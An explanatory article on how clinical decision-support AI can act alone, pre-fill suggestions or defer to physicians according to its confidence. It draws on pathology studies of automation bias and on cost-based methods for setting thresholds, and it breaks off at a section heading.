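# Matching a clinical AI's initiative to its confidence: automation, pre-filled suggestions and physician override

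## What does it mean for a clinical AI to take more or less initiative?

A clinical decision support system is a program that compares a patient's details with medical knowledge, or with patterns in earlier patients' records, and gives a clinician an assessment or a recommendation. Clinicians have used these programs since the 1980s and now mostly encounter them in the software they use to keep records and order drugs. The programs check doses, warn of drug interactions, prompt for overdue tests and suggest diagnosis codes, but a person usually still makes each decision.

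Some clinical AI systems settle certain cases without a clinician, propose an answer in others and leave the rest to clinicians, based on their own estimate of how likely they are to be right. A system's *initiative* is how much it does before a clinician asks for it or agrees to it. A design has *graded autonomy* if its initiative varies from case to case according to a stated rule.

### One drug order, three modes

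*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from a hospital in Heidelberg. Patients in Germany often arrive at hospital taking a drug that is not on the formulary, the hospital's list of approved drugs, and staff switch them to one that is. At Heidelberg, one in five of these substitutions were incorrect. The hospital developed a switching algorithm and built it into its ordering software, which could then switch drugs automatically in 91.6% of 202 medication consultations, with no errors.

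A successor to that program could attach a *confidence* to every switch, which is its estimate of how likely the proposed drug and dose are to be right in that case. Suppose a patient comes in on one brand of a blood-pressure tablet, and the hospital stocks the same ingredient at the same strength under another name. The confidence might be 99%, so the program *acts alone*. It writes the new order, and the nurse gives the stocked tablet. The physician can see the switch in the chart but doesn't need to do anything.

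A combination tablet that the pharmacy stocks only as two separate drugs is a little harder. At 85% confidence, the program *pre-fills* the order form with both drugs and doses, but nothing changes for the patient until the physician confirms. She has to read the entry, compare it with the old prescription, and accept, correct or clear it. For a slow-release drug with no close equivalent on the list, in a patient whose kidneys are failing, the confidence might be 40%, and the program *defers*. The physician gets the old prescription and an empty form and works out the order herself. Handing a case over is usually called *escalation* when the system would otherwise have acted alone.

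A good way to tell the modes apart is to ask what happens if the physician does nothing. The patient gets the new drug if the program acts alone, but not if it only pre-fills an answer. The physician makes the decision whether the program pre-fills or defers, but when it pre-fills, she starts from its answer instead of from the patient's case.

The confidence levels at which the program changes mode are its *thresholds*, for example 95% and 70%. Designers can calculate them from the harm errors cause and the time clinicians spend, or just pick them. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that the program handles alone. If Heidelberg let its program make every switch it could, coverage would be 91.6%, or 185 of the 202 consultations. Lowering the upper threshold raises coverage. All of this assumes reasonable *calibration*, meaning that switches with a stated confidence of 90% are right about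 90% of the time.

A physician *overrides* the program when she rejects, corrects or reverses what it proposed or did. Confirming a proposed dose that is twice the proper one is an error of *over-reliance*, while deleting a correct one is an error of *neglect*. Parasuraman and Riley drew this distinction in 1997, calling over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse" of automation. One cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour an automated answer over one's own judgement or over contrary evidence.

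A count of overrides does not show how many were mistakes. Miller (2002), in *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, cites a randomised trial in which ordering software warned doctors when a laboratory test looked redundant. The doctors cancelled 300 of 437 tests and overrode the warning for the other 137. On chart review, 41% of the overrides appeared justified, while the remaining 80 or so look like neglect.

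### Confidence, seriousness and fixed autonomy

*Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (2020) describes a clear case of initiative that follows confidence. Its prototype, Impetus, pre-fills a diagnosis when its confidence is high enough and leaves the slide to the pathologist when it is low. This arrangement is easy to confuse with two others.

Many other systems vary their initiative with the severity of the possible harm. Drug-interaction software may show a warning that the doctor must dismiss when a combination is dangerous, and an unobtrusive note when it is merely undesirable. Sutton and colleagues recommend something like this as a remedy for alert fatigue, in which clinicians who get too many trivial warnings start dismissing the important ones too. But severity doesn't measure how likely the program is to be right about a particular patient,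 so even a warning of serious harm may be more likely wrong than right.

Kim, Hu and colleagues (2025) also tie initiative to the situation. In *BehaviorSFT*, they trained language models to choose between reactive behaviour (answering only the question) and proactive behaviour (volunteering a concern). In one training example, a clinician asks the model to confirm a medication list, and the model should point out unasked that the chart shows a drug to which the patient is allergic. Kim and colleagues argue that the right balance depends on urgency, risk and the clinician's role. Their training labels depended on the type of task and its clinical context (looking up a fact was reactive, spotting an omission was proactive), not on the model's certainty. On the proactive tasks, one model scored 96.5% with this method and 95.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, a small gain on a benchmark that another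 language model had generated from published case reports.

The more serious the danger, the stronger the case for interrupting the doctor and the weaker the case for letting a program act alone, even when the program is confident. A hospital might let the drug-switch program swap one antacid for another at 90% confidence, but not one blood thinner for another. A sensible rule would probably consider both seriousness and confidence, with a higher confidence threshold for riskier drugs.

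Fixed autonomy means choosing the mode once for a whole task. The standard example is screening for diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char define autonomous AI as systems that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes the medical liability. The American Medical Association's *Appendix S* (2025), a classification published with its codes for medical services, also uses retinal imaging as its example of an autonomous service. The label applies to the whole service, so it is the same for an easy image and a doubtful one.

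### Where the idea of levels came from

Describing automation in levels comes from engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a human operator and a computer could share control of a remote underwater vehicle. Their ten levels run from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. Near the middle, the computer carries out its choice only if the human approves. At the next level, it goes ahead unless the human stops it in time. The boundary between pre-filling and acting alone lies between these two levels.

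Designers can automate some parts of a job more than others, which a single ladder of automation levels doesn't show. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that can be automated to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The drug-switch program always gathers and analyses information, because it must read the prescription and search the formulary before it can estimate its confidence. Its thresholds determine only how far it goes in choosing and carrying out an action. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. With pre-filling, for example, a physician who used to write orders now checks them.

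Medicine had meanwhile met a version of the problem with INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in general internal medicine that a University of Pittsburgh group began in the early 1970s. According to Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, one case took 60 to 90 minutes of a clinician's time. The clinician translated the patient's story into the program's vocabulary of about 5,000 findings, typed in the result, and watched while the program worked towards a diagnosis. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, partly blamed this model for the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs. Miller later wrote that clinicians facing a hard case seldom lose all their diagnostic ability and need help with the step where they are stuck. The successor, Quick Medical Reference,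 was a set of tools that answered narrower questions within seconds or a few minutes and left the clinician as the "pilot".

INTERNIST-1's conclusions had no effect until a physician acted on them. The complaint was that it took over the reasoning and left the physician to enter data. So requiring a human to confirm every output does not by itself determine how much of the decision the human makes. Miller also concluded that evaluations should measure the person and the system together. A program's accuracy on cases it analyses alone cannot show what happens when a doctor uses it.

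In 2020 Bitterman and colleagues brought the levels into the debate on medical AI, where the usual choice had been "assistive" or "fully autonomous". *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short statement of their proposal, describes it as a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. Its five levels depend on who is responsible for monitoring and responding to the patient, whether a clinician is available as backup, and how narrow the algorithm's intended setting is. They called this graded autonomy too, but the grade applies to an algorithm and its intended use and does not change from patient to patient.

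### A current scale

The same is true of the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, the scale that now matters most for US billing codes. It sorts software by its output and by the role of that output in care. The AMA's coding panel revised it in May 2026. The last column of the table below adds the closest of the three modes.

| Category | What the software produces | What the clinician does | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
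| Assistive | Relevant data, with no derived score and no conclusion | Interprets and reports | Deferring |
| Augmentative | A score, index or classification, with no independent conclusion | Uses the figure in reaching a decision | Deferring, with a figure to hand |
| Autonomous, level I | A recommended diagnosis or treatment | Must implement or reject it | Pre-filling |
| Autonomous, level II | A recommendation and an impending action | Has a reasonable opportunity to cancel it first | Acting alone, after notice |
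| Autonomous, level III | An action that starts automatically | Reviews performance, and can intervene | Acting alone |

"Autonomous" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech, since at level I nothing happens without a clinician's judgement. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, 43 CPT codes now carry one of these classifications, up from one in 2021. But the scale doesn't account for confidence, and the imagined drug-switch program would fall into different rows within one morning. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) comes a little closer to doing so with a three-level scale for medical agents. At the lowest level, the agent may pre-fill report templates, and a clinician confirms every decision. The agent runs a whole workflow at the highest level, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up, and exceptions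 go to a human.

### What more automation gains and loses

More automation saves clinicians time but gives them fewer chances to catch errors. According to *Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the more control the system has over the output, the less the user has. This is hard to dispute within a single case but less certain over a day's work, because a physician who no longer handles 185 routine switches has more attention for the 17 awkward ones.

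Checking an AI's work also takes a clinician's time. Jamieson and Goldfarb's *Clinical considerations when applying machine learning to decision-support tasks versus automation* discusses a trial in which a nurse or a robot gave 42 older adults a 52-item questionnaire. The robot completed 92.8% of its interviews without assistance, averaging 16.6 minutes to the nurse's 15. If the robot's answers are used without review, the nurse saves those 15 minutes. If she has to confirm or add to them, she still does part of the original task and must also check the robot's work. Jamieson and Goldfarb therefore reject the idea that decision support is "automation lite", and point out that badly integrated support can increase a clinician's workload.

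Intermediate modes are intended to keep people involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) says engineers are interested in them because operators with little to do lose track of what the system is doing. It is unclear whether a confirmation click counts as involvement. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) argues for widening a system's autonomy in stages as evidence accumulates, and one of its tests is whether the system overloads human reviewers with unnecessary noise.

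As an invented example, suppose the drug-switch program proposes 1,000 switches, 30 of them wrong. It acts alone on the 800 in which it is most confident, including 8 errors, and pre-fills the other 200, which contain 22. At half a minute each, the physician spends 100 minutes checking the pre-filled switches. If she catches nine errors in ten, she misses about 2, so about 10 errors reach patients in all. If the program instead pre-fills all 1,000, checking takes more than eight hours, and only 3 errors reach patients if she still catches nine in ten. But her attention may well drift, because 97 of every 100 proposals she checks are now correct. If she catches fewer than about two errors in three, more errors reach patients than when she checked only 200 switches and caught nine in ten, even though she spends five times as long checking.

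The partial check works well in this example only because most of the errors are in the orders the program was least confident about, which are the ones the physician reads. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the 200 pre-filled orders would contain about 6 of the 30 errors, and the other 24 would reach patients without review.

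## How did pathologists use a tool that changed its behaviour with its confidence?

Impetus, the pathology prototype, put all three modes into one tool. Hongyan Gu and three colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), built it and watched pathologists use it. They published their study, *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists*, in a journal in 2021.

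The pathologists were looking for breast cancer that had spread to the sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that fluid from the breast drains into. A laboratory slices the node, stains the tissue and scans it into an image of a billion or more pixels. The pathologist then sorts the slide into one of four categories. A macrometastasis is a tumour deposit larger than 2 mm, and a micrometastasis is a smaller deposit that is still larger than 0.2 mm or has more than 200 cells. Anything smaller counts as isolated tumour cells, and a slide with no tumour cells is negative.

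According to *Value of Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Lymph Node Metastases*, five-year survival is above 95% when breast cancer is localised and 85% when it has reached the lymph nodes. Pathologists find this spread hard to assess. *Translational AI and Deep Learning in Diagnostic Pathology* cites a study in which a later review changed the classification in up to 24% of cases.

### How Impetus chose its mode

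Impetus cut each scanned slide into small square patches. It first searched for patches that looked unlike the rest of the slide and drew yellow boxes around the two largest clusters. The pathologist could label a box as tumour or normal, or draw and label boxes of her own. Impetus retrained its classifier on these labels during the session, because tissue varies so much between patients that a model trained elsewhere often fails on new patients. The classifier then scored every patch from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain tumour.

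Impetus varied its role according to its confidence in the slide as a whole, an arrangement based on Eric Horvitz's principles for software that shares initiative with its user. At high confidence, Impetus diagnosed the slide in the background and marked it as done. The pathologist could accept the diagnosis by doing nothing, or reopen the slide and overwrite the diagnosis. At medium confidence, Impetus filled in the diagnosis box but left the slide unmarked, and the pathologist examined the slide with the AI's predictions available before confirming or correcting the entry. At low confidence, the pathologist saw the original slide and diagnosed it with little input from the AI.

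A patch counted as positive if its score was above 0.5, and as uncertain if its score was between 0.25 and 0.75. Impetus then went through these rules in order and stopped at the first that applied:

1. If the slide has more than 200 positive patches, and more than twice as many positive as uncertain ones, confidence is high.
2. If the slide has no cluster of unusual patches, confidence is low.
3. If it has more than 300 uncertain patches, confidence is low.
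4. If it has more than 200 positive patches, confidence is high.
5. In all other cases, confidence is medium.

Three invented slides, each with at least one unusual cluster, illustrate the rules. Slide A has 1,500 positive patches and 400 uncertain ones. Since 1,500 is more than twice 400, rule 1 makes it high confidence, and Impetus acts alone. Slide B has 40 positive and 90 uncertain patches, too few for any of the first four rules, so Impetus pre-fills a diagnosis. Slide C has 250 positive and 350 uncertain patches. It fails rule 1 because 250 is less than twice 350, and rule 3 then makes it low confidence, so Impetus defers.

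This confidence level is a rough category based on counts, with cut-offs the designers chose empirically, rather than an estimate of how likely the diagnosis is to be right. It also favours extensive tumours, since a small deposit may not cover 200 patches however clearly the classifier detects it. A patch that scores 0.6 is both positive and uncertain, so a slide with 250 such patches and no other positive or uncertain ones would fail rule 1, get past rule 3 and reach high confidence under rule 4, even though every patch classified as tumour had an uncertain score.

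The printed rules have a bigger problem with negative slides. If the classifier scores every patch close to zero, the slide has no positive patches and cannot satisfy rule 1 or rule 4, the only rules that give high confidence. It is rated medium confidence if it has an unusual cluster and low confidence if it doesn't. Yet the study reports how pathologists reacted to negative diagnoses made with high confidence. The software may have had another rule that the paper leaves out, or some of these diagnoses may actually have been pre-filled ones. It is therefore hard to be sure which mode the pathologists were reacting to when they distrusted a negative diagnosis.

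### What the pathologists did

Eight pathologists from UCLA's medical centre, with 1 to 43 years of experience, took part. Each diagnosed 16 slides in a session of about an hour, 12 with Impetus and four with ASAP, a plain slide viewer. Half the participants were meant to start with Impetus and half with ASAP. All the slides came from one hospital's contribution to a public dataset. The researchers watched the sessions, interviewed each pathologist after each tool, and sorted the comments into themes.

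The study was designed to test whether Impetus fitted into pathologists' work, and it included ASAP only to give participants a common point of comparison. It therefore has no figures for diagnostic accuracy and no version of Impetus that stayed in one mode. It can show how participants reacted to each mode, but not whether changing modes improved diagnoses.

When Impetus was highly confident that a slide contained a macrometastasis, the pathologists quickly confirmed it. The design allowed them to skip such slides, but they still looked, so in practice the tool was closer to pre-filling than to acting alone. The time saved was probably modest, because the tool took the most initiative on macrometastases, which are the easiest tumours for both pathologists and AI to find. The participants said they would rather have help with small tumours, which Impetus was poor at finding.

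The pathologists tended to redo the whole examination of negative slides by hand. One of them said, "I still felt like I had to look at those to confirm."

Pre-filled diagnoses had no noticeable effect. Gu and his co-designers suggest that information changes what a doctor does only if it points to a clear next action. That may be right, but an observer in the room could easily miss a small bias towards the pre-filled diagnosis. To detect one, the researchers would have had to compare diagnoses of the same slides with and without pre-filling.

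When the AI deferred, the pathologists were mostly unaware of it and worked as usual.

The pathologists made most use of the yellow boxes, which had little to do with these modes. In almost every trial they began by zooming in on the boxes, and nearly all the labels they gave were for those boxes. Only one pathologist looked for other regions to label. When the AI's predictions were wrong, the others usually made the diagnosis themselves instead of correcting the model. Several were also unsure how to interpret the areas outside the boxes. One asked, "Am I supposed to assume the rest of it is normal?"

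### Why a negative is harder to accept

A pathologist needs to find only one area of tumour to call a node positive, but she has to examine the whole slide to rule tumour out. If the AI reports a tumour and shows where it is, she can check that spot in seconds. If it reports no tumour, checking takes as long as making the diagnosis from scratch. She can save time only by accepting the result without checking it, and if it is wrong, the patient's cancer will be treated as though it had not spread.

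This limits what the AI can take over. Suppose 70 of 100 nodes are clear and the AI correctly marks them all as negative. A pathologist who rereads every negative still examines 70 full slides, and the AI has saved her time only on the other 30.

Some of this caution is ordinary good practice. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, from the university hospital in Utrecht, gives extra antibody staining of all negative cases as an example of a reference standard for finding tumours. Where a laboratory does this, even an experienced pathologist's negative reading gets a second test, so it would be odd to accept an AI's without one. The Utrecht group has since introduced AI assistance for the same lymph node task into routine work, in a trial reported in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*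 (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024).

As a remedy, the Impetus team suggested showing the five most suspicious regions even when the AI classifies a slide as negative. The pathologist would then have five places to check instead of a whole slide. They also suggested showing how common the disease is among similar patients, or showing similar images for comparison, but they didn't test any of these ideas.

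The five regions would help a pathologist find a tumour that Impetus had scored just below the cut-off, but not one it had given a low score, as it tended to do with small deposits. The classifier relied heavily on colour, and a small deposit hardly changes the colour of a patch. It also classified each patch separately, so it could not use the fact that cancer enters a node from the edge. A pathologist who checked five harmless regions and moved on might feel more certain of a wrong answer.

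### Was there really no automation bias?

The Impetus team reported seeing no automation bias. They said this was because the pathologists often didn't trust such an imperfect model and because the tool took less initiative when its confidence was low.

The study could not have shown much about automation bias. Eight people reading 12 slides each makes 96 readings with Impetus, and automation bias can appear only in those where the AI gave a wrong answer. Nobody knows how many there were, because the team collected too few new labels and so did not evaluate the retrained model. Even if there were ten, and no pathologist followed the AI in any of them, the true rate of over-reliance could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Trials of automation bias avoid this problem by including AI errors that the researchers know about.

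If pathologists resisted the AI because it was weak, the first of the team's reasons, they may resist a better tool less. Much stronger models for this task already existed. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* describes LYNA, a system trained on 270 lymph node slides. LYNA scored 99% on a standard measure of how well a model separates slides with tumour from slides without, but it found only 91% of the individual tumours. A pathologist who had seen it get many slides right would have more reason to trust it, and so would be more likely to miss a tumour that it missed.

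One pathologist may also have over-relied on Impetus, saying in an interview that using it took less effort because they were "focusing only on the attention areas" and not on the rest of the node. Work on the group's next tool showed the risk of doing this.

### What the group found next

The UCLA group later built tools for meningioma, a common brain tumour that pathologists grade partly by counting mitoses (dividing cells). These tools offered findings on every case and left the decision to the pathologist. They show how pathologists behave with a more useful AI, but they do not test a change of mode.

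In *xPath*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2020) gave 12 pathology professionals a tool that proposed a grade and listed the evidence for it, which users could approve or decline item by item. They graded 17 of 20 cases correctly with xPath, against 7 of 12 with a plain viewer. With so few cases, this apparent improvement could be due to chance. All three errors with xPath were grades that were too low, and the researchers traced them to over-reliance on the tool. The participants had spent most of their effort on the evidence the AI had found ("I got caught up in looking at the boxes," one said) and missed features it had not found.

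This error differs from accepting a wrong label. Every item these participants checked may have been correct, but they relied on the AI's list instead of doing their own search. That is a reason to doubt the five-regions remedy, which would direct attention in much the same way. Checking the AI also took time. Participants spent an average of 7 minutes 13 seconds on a case with xPath, 77 seconds longer than without it, although they rated working with it as much less effort.

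Unaided searches miss things too. In Gu, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath*, 15 participants looked for mitoses with and without a tool that guided them to promising areas. On one slide, the researchers traced the routes of three people searching by hand and three using NaviPath. The manual routes barely overlapped, and all three missed a piece of tissue rich in mitoses, which two of the three NaviPath users examined. On average, participants found 61% of the mitoses with the tool and 18% without it. They usually set its sensitivity high because they preferred dismissing false alarms to missing something. Gu and colleagues nevertheless warned that doctors who look only where the AI points will miss whatever it misses, while doctors who look everywhere save little work. They suggested that doctors form an overall impression of the slide before turning to the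 AI.

The group finally measured over-reliance and neglect directly. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 32 pathology professionals from ten institutions to mark the mitoses in 48 images. At least three months later, the participants marked the same images with AI assistance. For each cell where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, the researchers could see which answer the participant gave the second time.

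When participants had been right and the AI was wrong, they changed to the wrong answer 26.5% of the time on average. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they kept the wrong answer 22% of the time. So over-reliance and neglect were both common in the same group, despite an on-screen warning not to rely on the AI. The over-reliance figure is probably somewhat too high, because people also change their minds about difficult cells without any AI, and nobody did a second unaided reading to measure how often. But the AI's false alarms led more participants to make the same mistakes in the second round, which is what over-reliance would produce.

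| Who marked the mitoses | Share of marked cells that were mitoses | Share of mitoses found |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| One person with AI | 82.4% | 81.7% |
| Majority of three people with AI | 90.2% | 84.3% |
| AI alone | 96.1% | 84.1% |

The first row comes from *Enhancing mitosis quantification and detection in meningiomas with computational digital pathology* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a companion study of 41 pathologists and residents that also used 48 images with 88 mitoses. One person with AI did better than one without, but worse than the AI on its own. In *iSight* (2026), from another group, eight pathologists who judged stained tissue also improved after seeing the AI's suggestions but still scored below the AI.

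The participants also rarely checked the AI's stated confidence. They could right-click on any mark to see it, along with other explanations, but on average did so for only 14.5% of marks, and 14 of the 29 people who used the AI never did. If this is typical, a tool that merely displays its confidence will have little effect on most users. Impetus changed what the pathologist saw without requiring her to look up a number.

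Taking the majority answer of three randomly chosen participants reduced over-reliance from 26.5% to 3.6% and neglect from 22% to 15%. Participants who accepted the AI's mistakes mostly did so on different cells, so the other two in the group usually outvoted them. Gu and colleagues propose basing the group size on confidence, with three experts when both the AI and the humans are confident and more when the AI is not. They have not tested this, and it would need at least three pathologists for work that one does now.

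## How are the limits between acting, suggesting and deferring set?

The Impetus team picked its cut-offs by trial. Designers can instead calculate cut-offs by assigning a number to the harm from each thing that can go wrong, working out the average harm from each mode at a given confidence, and choosing the mode with the least. The method comes from office software and the theory of pattern recognition.

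### When software should act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

Horvitz gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, then:

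expected value of acting = p × (value of acting when she wants it) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when she doesn't)

Doing nothing has a formula of the same form. Plotted against p, the two formulas are straight lines that cross once, and LookOut should act when p is above the crossing point. Asking the user adds a third line. A needless question annoys her less than a needless appointment, but asking delays an appointment she did want. Asking therefore tends to be best in the middle of the range, with one threshold between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

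The threshold for acting should rise when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted window then does more harm, and fall when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm. LookOut also let users set their own thresholds. Horvitz noted that users who do this are implicitly judging how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

When a clinical AI defers, somebody still has to decide about the patient, so deferring takes up a clinician's time and exposes the patient to the clinician's own errors. Chow analysed a similar choice in work on pattern recognition that *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces back to 1957. Under Chow's rule, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it, a classifier should decline to answer when its highest probability is no more than 1 − c, where a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining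 has a loss of c. If the loss from handing over a case is 7% of the loss from an error, the classifier should answer only when its highest probability is above 93%.

### A worked example with three modes

Chow's rule has no place for pre-filling, but the same reasoning extends to it. The numbers here are invented, and the unit is one minute of a clinician's time. An error that nobody corrects is as bad as losing 100 minutes. Checking a pre-filled answer takes 1 minute, and the clinician misses 30% of the AI's errors. Working out a case by hand takes her 3 minutes, and she gets 4% of cases wrong. If q is the probability that the AI is wrong (1 minus its confidence), the expected costs are:

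- Acting alone: 100q
- Pre-filling: 1 + 0.3 × 100q = 1 + 30q
- Deferring: 3 + 0.04 × 100 = 7

| Confidence | Acting alone | Pre-filling | Deferring | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 1.3 | 7 | Acting alone |
| 95% | 5 | 2.5 | 7 | Pre-filling |
| 85% | 15 | 5.5 | 7 | Pre-filling |
| 70% | 30 | 10 | 7 | Deferring |

Let q be the probability that the AI is wrong. Acting alone and pre-filling have the same expected loss when 100q = 1 + 30q, which gives q of about 1.4%. Pre-filling and deferring have the same expected loss when 1 + 30q = 7, which gives q = 20%. The AI should therefore act alone above about 98.6% confidence, pre-fill from 80% to 98.6%, and defer below 80%. Without the option of pre-filling, Chow's rule would set a single limit between acting alone and deferring, at 93%.

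The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Act alone above | Defer below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 80% |
| Clinicians miss 60% of the AI's errors | 97.5% | 90% |
| An uncorrected error costs 1,000 | 99.9% | 86% |
| Clinicians spoil 1% of right answers when checking | 97.2% | 82.8% |
| Clinicians err in 20% of cases they work out by hand | 98.6% | 26.7% |
| Clinicians' time costs twice as much | 97.1% | 73.3% |

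If clinicians miss 60% of the AI's errors, pre-filling is worth using in fewer cases. Clinicians work out some of the remaining cases by hand, and the AI acts alone in others because a check that catches fewer errors is less worth a clinician's time. If clinicians missed more than about 86% of errors, pre-filling would never be the best mode. The rates at which clinicians miss AI errors, covered in a later section, therefore affect the thresholds as directly as the AI's accuracy does.

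A more harmful error pushes the upper limit towards 100%, because a minute of checking is worthwhile even when a serious error is unlikely. The lower limit rises too, but never above 86.7%. At that confidence the AI is wrong in 13.3% of cases and the clinician misses 30% of those errors, so 4% of the answers are still wrong after checking, which is the same as her error rate when she works alone.

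The first calculation assumed that clinicians never change a right answer to a wrong one while checking it. If they do this to 1% of right answers, the range for pre-filling narrows at both ends. If they do it to more than about 4%, the AI should never pre-fill.

It also assumed that clinicians are equally good at every case, which is less plausible, since slides that confuse the AI may well be hard for clinicians too. If clinicians get 20% of cases wrong when working without the AI, the cost of deferring rises from 7 to 23, and pre-filling has a lower cost until confidence falls below 27%. That threshold assumes clinicians still catch 70% of the AI's errors in cases they find hard themselves, which seems doubtful. Every row in the table also relies on the AI's confidence being accurate, which the next section gives reasons to doubt.

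The same algebra can show how much harm a hand-picked threshold implies. The drug-switch program in the first section acted alone when its confidence was above 95%. When a physician's check takes one minute and misses 30% of errors, 95% is the right limit only if a wrong drug is about as bad as losing 29 minutes of a physician's time. Most hospitals would presumably consider the harm greater, so they should set a higher threshold.

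A single threshold for all answers may also not be enough. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class do better. The test used satellite-type images of land, not patient data. Separate thresholds also make sense in medicine because a missed tumour usually does more harm than a false alarm. The AI should therefore need more confidence to act alone on "no tumour" than on "tumour".

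### Accuracy, coverage and reviewing time

Few hospitals would agree on how many minutes an error is worth, but they might find it easier to name an acceptable error rate or the number of cases their staff can review. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways of stating the problem. A designer can set a penalty for declining a case, fix the highest acceptable error rate and cover as many cases as possible within it, or fix the coverage and make as few errors as possible. The paper proves that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks cases by expected error and declines those above a single threshold.

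A curve of accuracy against coverage shows where the cut could go. To draw it, the designer sorts past cases with known answers from most to least confident, then calculates the AI's accuracy on the top 10%, the top 20% and so on up to the whole list. The curve starts high and falls towards the AI's overall accuracy if its more confident answers are more often right, and is roughly flat if confidence is unrelated to accuracy. The 1,000 invented drug switches in the first section give two points on such a curve, 99% accuracy at 80% coverage and 97% at full coverage.

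Reading a threshold off the curve requires less of the AI's confidence scores than the cost calculation does. The scores only need to put the cases in the right order, because the designer measures the error rate directly. A program that reports 99% confidence when it is right 95% of the time could still have a good curve, but the cost calculation would go wrong because it uses the 99% as a probability.

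The curve doesn't determine which point to choose. In *Confidence-based laboratory test reduction recommendation algorithm*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 62,479 hospital stays in Houston to find blood tests that patients could skip. The model recommends cancelling the next haemoglobin test only if it is confident enough that the result will be normal and stable. They trained separate models for different target coverages, with lower coverage meaning stricter selection, and reported that the system could drop 9.9% of haemoglobin tests. But they left the choice of a confidence threshold for clinical use outside the scope of their paper. Someone at the hospital would have to decide how many missed falls in haemoglobin to accept in exchange for fewer blood draws.

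In practice, the time clinicians have for review may determine the limits. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* considers the situation in which nobody can quantify the burden of handing over a case, but people can process only a limited number. Suppose the limits of 98.6% and 80% send 300 of a day's 1,000 cases to clinicians for checking and 150 for manual work, which takes 750 minutes in total. If the department has only 500 minutes, it has to move the limits. The least harmful way is to increase the weight given to each minute of clinicians' time when calculating the limits, until the work fits.

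If clinicians' time is valued twice as highly, the limits fall to 97.1% for acting and 73.3% for suggesting. The AI then acts alone in more cases, and clinicians only check some cases that they would otherwise have worked out themselves. Halving the weight given to errors would change the limits in the same way. A hospital with fewer staff would therefore give the AI more autonomy than a better-staffed one that uses the same AI and takes the same view of harm.

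### Learning where clinicians are likely to be right

A confidence threshold also doesn't account for where clinicians are stronger or weaker than the AI. Suppose an AI is 90% confident about each of two chest X-rays. Radiologists are right about 99% of X-rays like the first, but only 80% of X-rays like the second. With the costs above, acting alone costs 10 for either X-ray, while deferring costs 4 for the first and 23 for the second. If the AI can only act or defer, it should defer on the first and act on the second, but any confidence threshold would treat both the same way.

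Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how a program can learn from data when to answer and when to defer. The program trains on past cases that include the right answer and an expert's decision. It learns a classifier, which answers, and a rejector, which decides whether to hand the case over. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) treats "defer" as one more possible answer. Deferring carries a fixed penalty β for consulting the expert, plus a penalty α if the expert would be wrong. In the worked example, α is 100 and β is 3.

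Standard training methods can't minimise this loss directly, because it jumps whenever an answer changes from right to wrong. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth substitute based on the loss function that most classifiers use. They proved the substitute "consistent", which means that minimising it also gives the best rule for the original loss, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together can also fit the classifier more closely to the cases it will keep.

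A system that uses information about the expert to decide when to defer can still benefit from estimating its own uncertainty. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added uncertainty estimates to learned deferral and tested the result on several diagnoses. For fluid around the lungs, the method deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% without the estimates. Both versions had an F1 score of 0.96, a measure that falls with missed cases and false alarms.

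### CoDoC

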